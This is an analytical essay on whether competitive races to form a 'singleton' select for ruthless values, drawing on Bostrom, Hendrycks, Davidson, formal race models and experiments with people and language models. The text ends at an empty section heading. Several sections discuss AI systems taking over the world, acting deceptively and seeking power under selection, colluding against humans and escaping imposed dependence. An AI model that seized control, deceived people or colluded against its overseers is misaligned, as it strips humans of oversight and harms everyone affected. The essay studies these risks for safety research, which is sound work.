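# Competitive selection in the race that produces a singleton

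## The case for a singleton and the objection from the race

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s, and interest in it comes largely from a worry about competition. When firms, states or (one day) machines compete for long enough, those that spend effort on anything other than competing, including much of what people care about, tend to shrink or disappear. A singleton has no competitors, so it could stop this process.

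The difficulty is in getting a singleton. If a contender gains the power to end all competition by beating every rival, competition has already shaped it through selection, the process by which some contenders gain power or survive more often than others because of their traits. Ending competition at that point might make ruthless values permanent, where "ruthless" means willing to impose harm or serious risk on others in order to win.

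### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency at the top must have two powers. It must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It must also be able to effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not meet the first condition if independent space colonies or aliens lay within reach.

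The definition is otherwise loose. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten, or an "upload" (a human mind running on a computer) that has enhanced itself and taken over the world. Bostrom also includes two cases with no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold the same basic values, and the values together with the people who hold them make up the "agency". In the other, a moral code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check that others do too, joining benefits even those who would rather not, and the code becomes universal. A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. Its inhabitants could pursue their own goals and vote on its policy, and a machine singleton might do so little beyond guaranteeing security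 that people hardly noticed it.

All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His evidence is the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states to international bodies, along with technologies such as surveillance and AI that might continue it. The objection concerns how a singleton comes to exist, which the definition leaves open.

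### Why a local power would not be enough

The main reason for wanting a singleton comes from *The Future of Human Evolution*, in which Bostrom (2004) argues against the view that evolution, having produced minds and civilisation, will go on producing good things. He gives two examples involving uploaded minds, which could copy themselves almost instantly. In one, uploads find it efficient to outsource arithmetic, then language, then decisions to specialised modules, until the economy is enormous but no conscious beings are left to benefit from it. In the other, the workers stay conscious, but those who do non-stop drudgery outcompete the rest, and humour, love, games and art disappear.

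Present-day people are a poor guide to whether this could happen, because human desires lag behind human circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would give all the sperm he could to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. These unusual preferences and slow reproduction have let the economy outgrow the population, which is why average incomes could rise. Beings that copied themselves at will would lose this protection. Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as costly signals of quality, like a peacock's tail, because uploads need no mates to impress and an auditor could certify their qualities more efficiently. He adds that some costly signals are worthless in themselves.

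Bostrom calls agents who keep spending on such things *eudaemonic*. If the spending lowers their fitness, meaning the rate at which a type survives and multiplies, agents who skip it multiply faster, and even a small minority of them ends up dominant. One remedy would be to stop agents who skip the spending from ever arising, and Bostrom thinks this hopeless. Exact copying can suppress random mutation, but learning, enhancement and new combinations of mental modules would still produce unexpected characters, and some people alive today would happily choose the efficient life. The other remedy is to change which types are fittest by taxing outsourcing, subsidising eudaemonic minds and banning the most dangerous types. Every society with laws already shapes its members' prospects in this way.

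Suppose that one country adopts such a policy alone. The policy reduces output, so selection now acts among countries. Rivals that pursue only output outgrow the protective country, which dwindles, dies out or abandons the policy. It may abandon the policy early because it foresees this outcome. An agency without external competitors avoids the problem, because there is no higher level of selection at which its lower output would put it at a disadvantage.

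If two powers start with equal wealth, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other, which protects its eudaemonic citizens, grows by 2 per cent, the protective power will hold about 27 per cent of their combined wealth after a century and less than 1 per cent after five centuries. By then it will also be some 20,000 times richer than when it started. Bostrom distinguishes extinction from shrinking to a tiny share of a growing total, but he counts the second as a disaster too, because so many resources go to worse uses. Whether the protective power keeps even that share depends on somebody enforcing its property rights, and Bostrom doubts that anyone reliably would.

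Bostrom's argument depends on the assumption that the dystopian course is the default, and he sees no strong reason for or against that assumption. It is also unclear which competitors make a singleton necessary. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, every party would prefer smaller arsenals, so all have a reason to want a credible agreement, which would solve the problem. An agreement that bound everyone permanently would come close to being a singleton on Bostrom's broad definition. The harder problem is a competitor that wants only to grow and consume, which Carlsmith calls a locust. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and it has no interest in a treaty against doing so. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of constraint on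 competition, at least against values like these. This case is narrower than Bostrom's, and it weakens if few such agents would ever arise.

### What Bostrom and Carlsmith fear from one

Bostrom does not claim that every singleton is better than none. If a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, and their technologies may spread to it. A bad singleton would have no other states to help in these ways. Bostrom writes, "All the eggs are in one basket." Surveillance and mind control might then keep the singleton stable forever. The 2004 paper ends with the same concern, that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

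Carlsmith is uneasy about holding competition down, which might mean limits on reproduction, technology and the settlement of space. He compares this to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. He also asks whether anyone could do it, since selection goes on at many levels, including inside the controlling power, where agents who come to want power for its own sake may also gain an edge. And people who campaign for control from the top may get a much worse version than they had in mind.

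The arguments so far treat a bad singleton as something that might happen. The objection from the race is stronger because it gives a reason to expect a singleton to be bad. Bostrom briefly comes close to this objection when he lists the advantages of a singleton. One of them is avoiding a world in which one state or elite gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else. He adds that such a group might itself become a singleton, whereas a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

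### The objection

Call the *victor* whoever gains a decisive strategic advantage, that is, a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world and keep it. The objection then runs:

1. The power to stop competition is itself won in a competition.
2. That competition favours ruthless behaviour.
3. It favours ruthless values too.
4. The victor keeps those values after winning.
5. So the singleton makes ruthless values permanent.

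The objection fails if any one of its four premises is false, though the singleton might still turn out badly for an unrelated reason, such as incompetence.

Several writers have stated parts of the objection from the race, though for other purposes. Davidson (2025) does so most directly in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note for Forethought, which asks whether a human who used AI to seize the world would be worse than an AI that seized it unaided. He points out that someone who decides to take over is likely to be less moral than average and more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness, psychopathy). The essay *What is malevolence?* similarly claims that people in power are substantially more likely than the general population to behave malevolently, partly because malevolence is associated with gaining and keeping power.

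Both are expectations about who seeks power or already holds it. Neither shows that the worst of those who seek it are the most likely to get it, which must also be true for the objection to hold if the race itself is supposed to select among them.

Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will shape which AI agents succeed. Natural selection operates wherever systems vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and he argues that AI agents will meet these conditions. He expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to adopt whichever agents work best, and those agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and lightly constrained.

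### What each premise needs

A singleton wins the power to stop competition through a race only if several contenders had a chance of getting that power and it beat the rest. Bostrom's definition also allows a singleton to form in other ways. Support for one could grow by consent, perhaps after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. Values could also converge, or a self-enforcing moral code could spread.

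These routes avoid the race less completely than they appear to. Convergence of values involves no selection if people reflect and come to agree, but the objection applies in full if the people who disagreed lost out, and the resulting worlds could look the same. A code that favours its own followers competes with other codes and wins because it spreads well, which does not mean it is good. Even a treaty is a bargain among powers that survived earlier contests. A route avoids the race only to the extent that its outcome did not depend on which competitors could defeat the others.

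Competition favours ruthless behaviour only if contenders differ in how ruthless they are and the more ruthless win more often because of it. One reason to expect this comes from formal models of races in which a contender can trade safety for speed. Hendrycks also argues that an AI agent told not to get caught breaking the law has every option open to an agent told never to break it, plus a few more, so it does better whenever one of the extra options is useful. This reasoning is sound if others cannot tell what sort of agent they are dealing with. If they can, the extra options may drive away partners and lenders, or lead the agent's neighbours to unite against it.

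The premise about values requires more. Ruthless behaviour can be a means to almost any end, including a kind one. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to gather resources and hold off rivals as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. If pressure makes all contenders act alike, the contest can't select among their values, and premise 3 is false even though premise 2 is true. Premise 3 holds only if values affect performance. Carlsmith lists some ways they might. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may have frail humans to protect, or may stop to think about harm that a less reflective rival never considers.

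Tomasik accepts that patient, strategic altruists could remain competitive but expects them to stay a minority. He is also wary of this kind of argument, since it is easy to build convincing arguments for opposite conclusions. His starting guess is that the far future will have roughly the same mix of egoists and altruists as today's elites. This is a reasonable default, and it would make the objection much weaker than its wording suggests.

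The victor will keep its ruthless values only if they are terminal values (things it wants for their own sake) and survive old age, succession, changes of mind and disputes among heirs. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can suppress threats, but it does not follow that it will use this ability to freeze its own values. Lock-in, the state in which nobody inside or outside the singleton can change its values, therefore needs a separate argument. Bostrom's reasoning about external competitors supports both sides, because once the rivals are gone, nothing rewards or punishes ruthlessness.

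### Leader, organisation or machine

The premises also fare differently depending on what the race selects.

Competition may select a person, since contests inside a party, a company or an army decide who leads it. The correlation that *What is malevolence?* describes would apply to those contests. A leader has values in the ordinary sense, so premise 3 is easy to understand here. But leaders die or lose office, and the traits that win the top job need not be the ones that help an organisation beat its rivals.

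It may instead select an organisation or a state, for which it is less clear what "values" means. Hendrycks recalls that in 2010 the US Department of Agriculture was campaigning for Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration, was urging them to eat less saturated fat. In such a body, competition preserves mostly rules, budgets and habits. An organisation staffed by decent people can behave ruthlessly, and a change of staff or charter can alter it after victory. So an organisation may fit premise 2 well and the later premises poorly.

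The race may instead select the AI system itself. Hendrycks imagines a war in which commanders put the chance of losing control of autonomous weapons at 10 per cent and the chance of defeat without them at 100 per cent. Both sides may rationally take the gamble, and the AIs would then win the AI race. Selection could also act far faster on machines than on people or states. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. Bostrom expects exact copying to reduce errors to almost nothing, which would help the resulting values last.

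Yet Hendrycks's argument shows less about values than the word "selfish" suggests. He uses it to mean tending to spread one's own information at the expense of others, and he says that AIs can behave selfishly with or without intent. That supports premise 2 for machines but leaves premise 3 open. Davidson describes how an AI that takes over could behave ruthlessly in pursuit of aims that people might approve of. Its makers might have succeeded in giving it good values and failed only to instil an aversion to seizing power, though the takeover would suggest that they had failed completely with its values.

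### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

If the trouble is that one contender wins, a natural response is to pool power before anyone does. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. Many AIs with differing goals would band together with humans to stop any one AI from seizing control. He models this on what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls a reverse dominance hierarchy. The strongest male rules among capuchin monkeys, but human groups gang up on would-be tyrants, and weapons let the weak threaten the strong. Hendrycks wants developers to build the technical means for such cooperation early because unsafe design choices are hard to remove later, and he cites the internet's security as an example.

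Hendrycks acknowledges that the arrangement works only while no agent is stronger than all the others combined, and that power is often far more concentrated than this. He cites eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of the world. Weapons might not offset the advantage of AIs that are hard to destroy. AIs that have learned to cooperate might collude against humans, so humans must stay part of the arrangement, but they have little to offer advanced machines in return. As an example of a partnership between unequals, Hendrycks cites corals, which shelter the algae that feed them. But he concedes that AIs would do better without humans, so designers would have to impose any dependence artificially, and evolutionary pressure might eventually lead AIs to escape it.

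The proposal can therefore defeat premise 1 only where power is still spread widely enough for a coalition to outweigh its strongest member. Once a contender has a decisive strategic advantage, power is no longer spread that widely, and Hendrycks says that the Leviathan "would be useless" against an agent stronger than all the others combined.

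## What race models say about who wins

Premise 2 requires that more ruthless contenders win more often. If competitive pressure makes all contenders cut corners equally, the winner will have acted ruthlessly but will be no more ruthless than those it beat.

Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have built simple mathematical models of technology races. Most of these models are about the risk of a disaster, but the same equations give each contender's chance of winning.

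### Teams with the same motives

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

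The number µ sets how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, teams differ widely in ability, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able, so the one that drops its precautions wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the team's enmity, is how much worse it finds a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

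Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because research groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams are then in identical positions, so all n of them choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

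- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The gain is therefore εse/µ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by ε. The loss is therefore ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en), capped at 1. With e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 1/2, while five teams each choose s = 1/5 and the risk is 4/5.

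If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', the same balancing gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams take fewer precautions because they rarely win, so the extra risk seldom harms them. With two teams and e = µ = 1, each chooses s = x/2. The stronger team has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3. With five teams, s = x/5, the strongest has an average capability of 5/6, and the risk is also 5/6.

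If every capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader sets its safety at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to set its own safety below Δ(1 − e)/e, and winning with so little safety is worth less to it than letting the leader succeed. At e = 1, the runner-up would have to take no precautions, which makes disaster certain.

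The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to µ = 1 and gives the chance of a disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, because a larger field is then less likely to produce a weak winner. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own.

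Competition makes these teams less safe than a team with no rivals, which would choose s = 1, but the race selects only for capability, not for low safety. All the teams have the same enmity. If nobody knows any team's capability, they all choose the same safety level, so capability alone decides who wins. If each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team always wins and is also the safest. In the two-team example, the loser's safety averages 1/6, half the winner's. If capabilities are public, the most capable team wins again, and a rival could beat it only by being less safe.

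### When one team is less careful, and the filter of disasters

Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that enmity could differ between teams, but they do not work out the consequences. A simple worked example, which is not one of their results, shows what might follow. It assumes the teams' safety levels instead of deriving them, so it is not an equilibrium.

If two teams with µ = 1 have safety levels of 0.25 and 0.75, the more careful team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than 0.5, which happens with probability 0.5²/2, or 12.5 per cent. The less careful team therefore wins 87.5 per cent of the time, which is the selection that premise 2 describes.

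Disasters then eliminate reckless winners more often than careful ones. The less safe team wins and avoids a disaster in 0.875 × 0.25, or about 22 per cent, of all races. The careful team does so in 0.125 × 0.75, or about 9 per cent. Among races that end without a disaster, the less safe team therefore wins about 70 per cent. Its odds of being the winner fall from 7:1 to 7:3, but it remains the more likely winner.

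It can reverse them under other assumptions. The table gives the same calculation for three cases.

| µ | Safety levels | Less safe team wins | Its share of the disaster-free wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 87.5% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 72% | 46% |
| 1 | 0.05 and 0.50 | 85% | 36% |

When ability matters twice as much, the reckless team wins less often, and excluding the wins that end in disaster is enough to give the careful team a small majority of the rest. An extremely reckless team wins often, but its wins almost always end in disaster, so it is unlikely to found a lasting singleton.

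The filter has two limits. First, it changes only what one should expect of a singleton, given that one exists. It does not give power to the careful team when the reckless one fails, because in this model a disaster is the end for everyone. Second, it selects only against recklessness that endangers the winner's own prize. It does not select against stealing a rival's research, lying to regulators or threatening opponents, because these harm other people without making the contender's own AI more likely to go wrong.

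The fixed safety levels also exaggerate the selection, because real contenders respond to one another. Suppose that one team has an enmity of 1 and the other 0.5, that µ = 1, and that neither knows its capability. Let d be the amount by which the milder team's safety exceeds the hostile team's. The hostile team wins with probability P = 1/2 + d − d²/2, and its chance rises at the rate 1 − d as it gives up safety. Balancing gain against loss for each team, as before, gives two conditions:

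- for the hostile team, with safety h, h(1 − d) = P;
- for the milder team, with safety m, (m − h/2)(1 − d) = 1 − P.

The solution is d ≈ 0.11, with h ≈ 0.68 and m ≈ 0.78. The hostile team wins about 60 per cent of all races and about 57 per cent of those that end without disaster.

Two hostile teams would each have chosen 0.5, and two mild teams would each have chosen 1. When a hostile team faces a mild one, their choices move most of the way towards a common level. Some selection for enmity remains, and enmity is part of a team's values, not only its behaviour. But the hostile team's advantage is only 57 to 43, so an observer would learn little about the winner's character from one such contest.

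### When the most reckless contender sets the pace

In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), this convergence is more extreme. Every contender in his model ends up with a working technology, and any of them can set off a catastrophe that destroys them all. His opening example is the atomic bomb, which some physicists on the American project feared might ignite the atmosphere.

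Each of N contenders chooses x, the looseness of its restrictions. Somewhere there is a critical level of x that triggers a catastrophe, but nobody knows where, so the chance of a catastrophe is F(x), which rises with the loosest x that anyone has chosen. If nothing goes wrong, contender i wins the contest with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α),

where α measures how decisive an advantage is. If α is close to 0 the contest is nearly a lottery, and if α is very large the strongest contender almost always wins. A catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone, losing is worth 0 and winning is worth π, which can differ between contenders. A contender with π = 0.1 thinks a catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good.

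A contender with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival will loosen them to that rival's level. Doing so raises its chance of winning and leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged, because the rival's choice has already determined it. So in any equilibrium where contenders make definite choices, they all choose the same x, however differently they value victory.

Which common level they choose depends only on the contender with the highest π, whom Polborn calls the most reckless player. The others would rather match a loose rival than fall behind it, so a common level holds unless the most reckless contender wants to be looser still. Maximum looseness is always an equilibrium. Polborn, following an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, treats the safest equilibrium as the one the contenders would naturally settle on.

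This is *converged behaviour*, in which competitive pressure makes all contenders act alike although their values differ. If every contender chooses the same x, each wins with probability 1/N whatever its π, a consequence that Polborn does not draw out. Wanting victory more gives a contender no advantage, because its rivals have already matched its choice.

The risk can still be large. If it rises linearly with x, Polborn's formula for the chance of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 1/(1 + k), where k = N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ) and π is the value for the most reckless contender. Two contenders with π = 0.1 and α = 3 run a risk of about 7 per cent. Replacing one of them with a contender for whom π = 1 raises the risk to 33 per cent, although each still has an even chance of winning. If α is 30 and both have π = 0.1, the risk is 42 per cent. For any given values of π, nobody exercises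 any restraint above some level of α, even if they all consider the prize trivial compared with the danger.

The risk in this model is highest with two contenders. Loosening slightly raises a contender's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which is 1/4 for two contenders and 4/25 for five, while its own death is just as bad however many others die. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk falls from about 7 per cent with two contenders to 4.5 per cent with five. Polborn proves this for the safest equilibrium when the most reckless contender has a π of no more than 1. Polborn also assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than existing contenders. If each new entrant might have a higher π than anyone before it, a larger field could be more dangerous.

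Armstrong and colleagues mostly find the reverse, as does Polborn in later work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases their total speed and the risk of doom. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. So the effect of having fewer finalists depends on how much firms must give up for safety, and neither result supports a general rule.

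The exact tie in Polborn's model also depends on loosening restrictions being free. He notes that if loosening them cost money, as investment does, contenders who care much less about winning might choose a lower x. They would then win less often, and the race would begin to select for eagerness. His model also assumes that all contenders are equally able, so they differ in strength only because some loosen restrictions more than others.

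A further exception is a contender who will accept no risk of ending humanity for the sake of victory. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, at first said that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending humanity. Polborn represents this as π = 0. Such a contender gains nothing by matching its rivals and may as well stay behind, so the race does select against it. But by Polborn's account, Compton later went ahead once calculations had put the chance of ending humanity slightly below about three in a million. In the model, being more ruthless is no advantage among contenders who will accept some risk for victory.

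Polborn also applies the model to criminal gangs fighting over a city. Violence helps a gang win, but too much brings a government crackdown on all the gangs. Ruthlessness here means harming others rather than risking an accident, but the same convergence follows, with the most aggressive gang determining how violent every gang becomes.

### How luck and knowledge change the result

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. Real races involve more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, account for this with a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because teams gain more by cutting corners. This agrees with Polborn's result for α.

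They also qualify the finding that knowledge is dangerous. States that learn about their rivals' capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and both cut corners. A preliminary version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), found that public knowledge was more dangerous only in highly decisive races. In noisier races, it was often safer for states to know where their rivals stood.

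In the 2022 draft's model, states that are behind take more risks than those ahead, and they win more often as the race becomes noisier. The result that the most capable team wins and is also the safest therefore holds only if luck plays no part, since otherwise a laggard that took more risks will sometimes win. A noisier race is less dangerous for most contenders but also less likely to be won by the most careful one.

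The risk of disaster may also depend partly on the losers' precautions. When the draft assumes this, the danger grows, because the losers tend to be weak teams that cut corners and each team is tempted to rely on the care of others. The filter also weakens, because a careful winner can now be harmed by its rivals' recklessness, so disasters no longer fall mainly on reckless winners.

In all these models, the contenders have already decided to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, covers when they would prefer not to. A win is worth W to a side, and a rival's win is worth −W. With probability p, the winner loses control of its AI, which is worth −D to everyone. If the rival pauses, building alone has an expected value of (1 − p)W − pD, which is more than the 0 from a joint pause only when p is below W/(W + D). In the post's example, a disaster is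 nine times as bad as victory is good, so the threshold is 10 per cent.

When p is below the threshold, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side builds regardless of what the other does. Above it, the race is a Stag Hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it is sure the other will, but builds if it expects the other to build. In a Stag Hunt, two sides that could verify each other's conduct might not race, and premise 1 would fail. But each side uses its own estimate of p and its own view of what victory is worth. If even one side puts p below its threshold, the race restarts, so even before anybody wins, the field may lean towards those least worried about the danger.

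### What evolutionary models add

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, has worked with several co-authors on models in which contenders copy whichever strategies earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) presents the most recent of these models and an experiment in which people played the same game.

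Two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in each round. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The companies share a benefit of 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a Safe company loses 1 point. Two Safe companies therefore earn 1 point each, and two Unsafe companies earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe one earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. When it ends, the company that is ahead wins 100 points, or they split the prize if they are level.

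Only the winner risks a setback, or both racers if they tie. A setback wipes out everything a racer has earned, and its probability is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that racer chose Unsafe. If the maximum risk is 60 per cent, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

The model has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the rival's last move, and start Unsafe and then copy. Players switch to another strategy with a probability that depends on how much more it earns, and occasionally pick one at random. When switching depends strongly on earnings, always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, starting Unsafe and then copying dominates at 60 per cent, and starting Safe and then copying dominates at 90 per cent.

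A rival can always beat the Always Safe strategy by playing Unsafe once and then copying its opponent. The rival finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round game where the maximum setback risk is 90 per cent, the rival's risk is only 10 per cent.

The result at 90 per cent is odder, because the loser does better on average than the winner. Suppose that a player who starts Safe and then copies its opponent meets one who always plays Unsafe, and that the game lasts nine rounds. The copier finishes half a step behind, loses, and keeps its 16.6 points. The winner has 118.4 points but a 90 per cent chance of losing them, so it keeps about 11.8 on average. Disasters again act as a filter, but here they affect which player others imitate, the loser in this case, rather than who comes first. After a race for a decisive strategic advantage there may be nobody left to imitate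 anyone, so the evolutionary model is a better guide to a long sequence of smaller contests than to the last one.

### What people did in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them. They matched participants in pairs, told them they ran competing companies, and showed them each other's moves, earnings and progress after every round. The 100-point prize was worth £2. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

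The data supported neither of the two main preregistered predictions. People chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent, although they were predicted to play Safe more often at 90. A person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10 per cent condition later, after seeing behaviour that differed from their original model's predictions. People in this condition chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. That difference is significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that take account of the players' backgrounds and the course of the game. The groups also differed, as South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent condition and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent condition.

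The paper's main claims come from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns that weren't predicted in advance and so are more likely to pick up chance patterns. The strongest claim is that players tended to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one regression. In a separate regression that gave each pair its own baseline, the coefficient was less than half as large and on the edge of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response may therefore come from reckless players happening to be paired with each other.

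The effect in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe when both players had just chosen Safe, but this result is significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The effect reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The experiment gives some support to the idea that players who are behind take more risks, but does not establish it.

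A later analysis of the same data found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The rules guarantee some gap, because both players take the same number of rounds and Unsafe is always the faster move, so whoever plays it more often finishes ahead. The existence of a gap is therefore not direct evidence for premise 2. Its size is more informative, and 16 points is only about one and a half moves over nine rounds. Winners and losers in the same pair also behaved alike, and more so as the maximum risk rose. This fits players converging on similar behaviour better than it fits a contest between cautious and reckless players.

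The experiment measured how willing people were to risk their own small winnings. Their choices could not harm third parties, and the worst that could happen to a rival was losing. People might cut fewer corners if doing so could hurt strangers, or more if the prize were control of the world. The experiment is fair evidence that rivals match each other's pace, but poor evidence about ruthlessness.

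### What language models did

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this game in two-player races and compared them with the human players. The 16-point gap between human winners and losers comes from their analysis, which found a similar gap of about 20 points between winning and losing models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano at 54 per cent.

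Individual people varied a great deal, and their patterns of play covered all eleven types the researchers found, while most of the models kept to a few. All of Claude Opus 5's games, for instance, fell into two types, both of which began with each side playing Safe. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was.

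When the race selects an AI system, the outcome depends on whether models adapt to their rivals. People in the experiment drifted towards their rivals' behaviour, which leaves few differences for selection to act on. If models' habits are fixed and differ widely, the faster model wins. Pham and colleagues did not observe whether a cautious model keeps its habits when a reckless one overtakes it, because the models played against copies of themselves.

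The models also may not always have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Giving it the arithmetic for each option raised its rate of Unsafe play from 52 to 61 per cent. The seven models in the main comparison did not take the full test, and the researchers call all their findings exploratory.

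The instructions had the largest effect. The prompt described the company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. In a race between systems like these, much of what looks like a difference in the machines' dispositions could be a difference in their operators' instructions.

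## Risk-taking and overconfidence among contest winners

In the race models, contenders take risks with safety to go faster. They can also gamble on their choice of method. A laboratory can refine a method it understands or stake its budget on one that will probably fail but could put it far ahead of every rival. If only the best result earns anything, the gamble can be the better choice even when its average result is worse. Competition might therefore favour reckless or overconfident contenders, whether or not they are willing to harm anyone.

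### Why a single prize rewards variance

Suppose ten contenders compete for one prize. One always scores 5, and the other nine each score 10 or 0 with equal chances, so all ten average 5. The steady contender wins only if all nine gamblers score 0, which happens once in 512 contests. Each gambler wins about 11 per cent of the time.

The gamblers can be much less able than the steady contender and still do well. If each scores 10 only 30 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise, it averages 3, and the steady contender would beat any one of them in 70 per cent of contests. Against all nine at once, the steady contender would win 4 per cent of contests. The table gives its chance of winning.

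| Number of gamblers | Gamblers average 5 | Gamblers average 3 | Gamblers average 1 | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 49% | 81% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 24% | 66% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 4% | 39% | 10% |

A gambler is no worse off scoring 0 than scoring 4, because it loses either way. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) give as examples investment funds that take very risky positions to get onto year-end lists of top performers, and sports clubs that almost go bankrupt trying to win.

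If the steady contender understands this, it will gamble too. The contenders then behave alike, as in the race models, and the contest selects for an appetite for risk only if their attitudes to risk differ and stay fixed.

### When attitudes to risk are fixed

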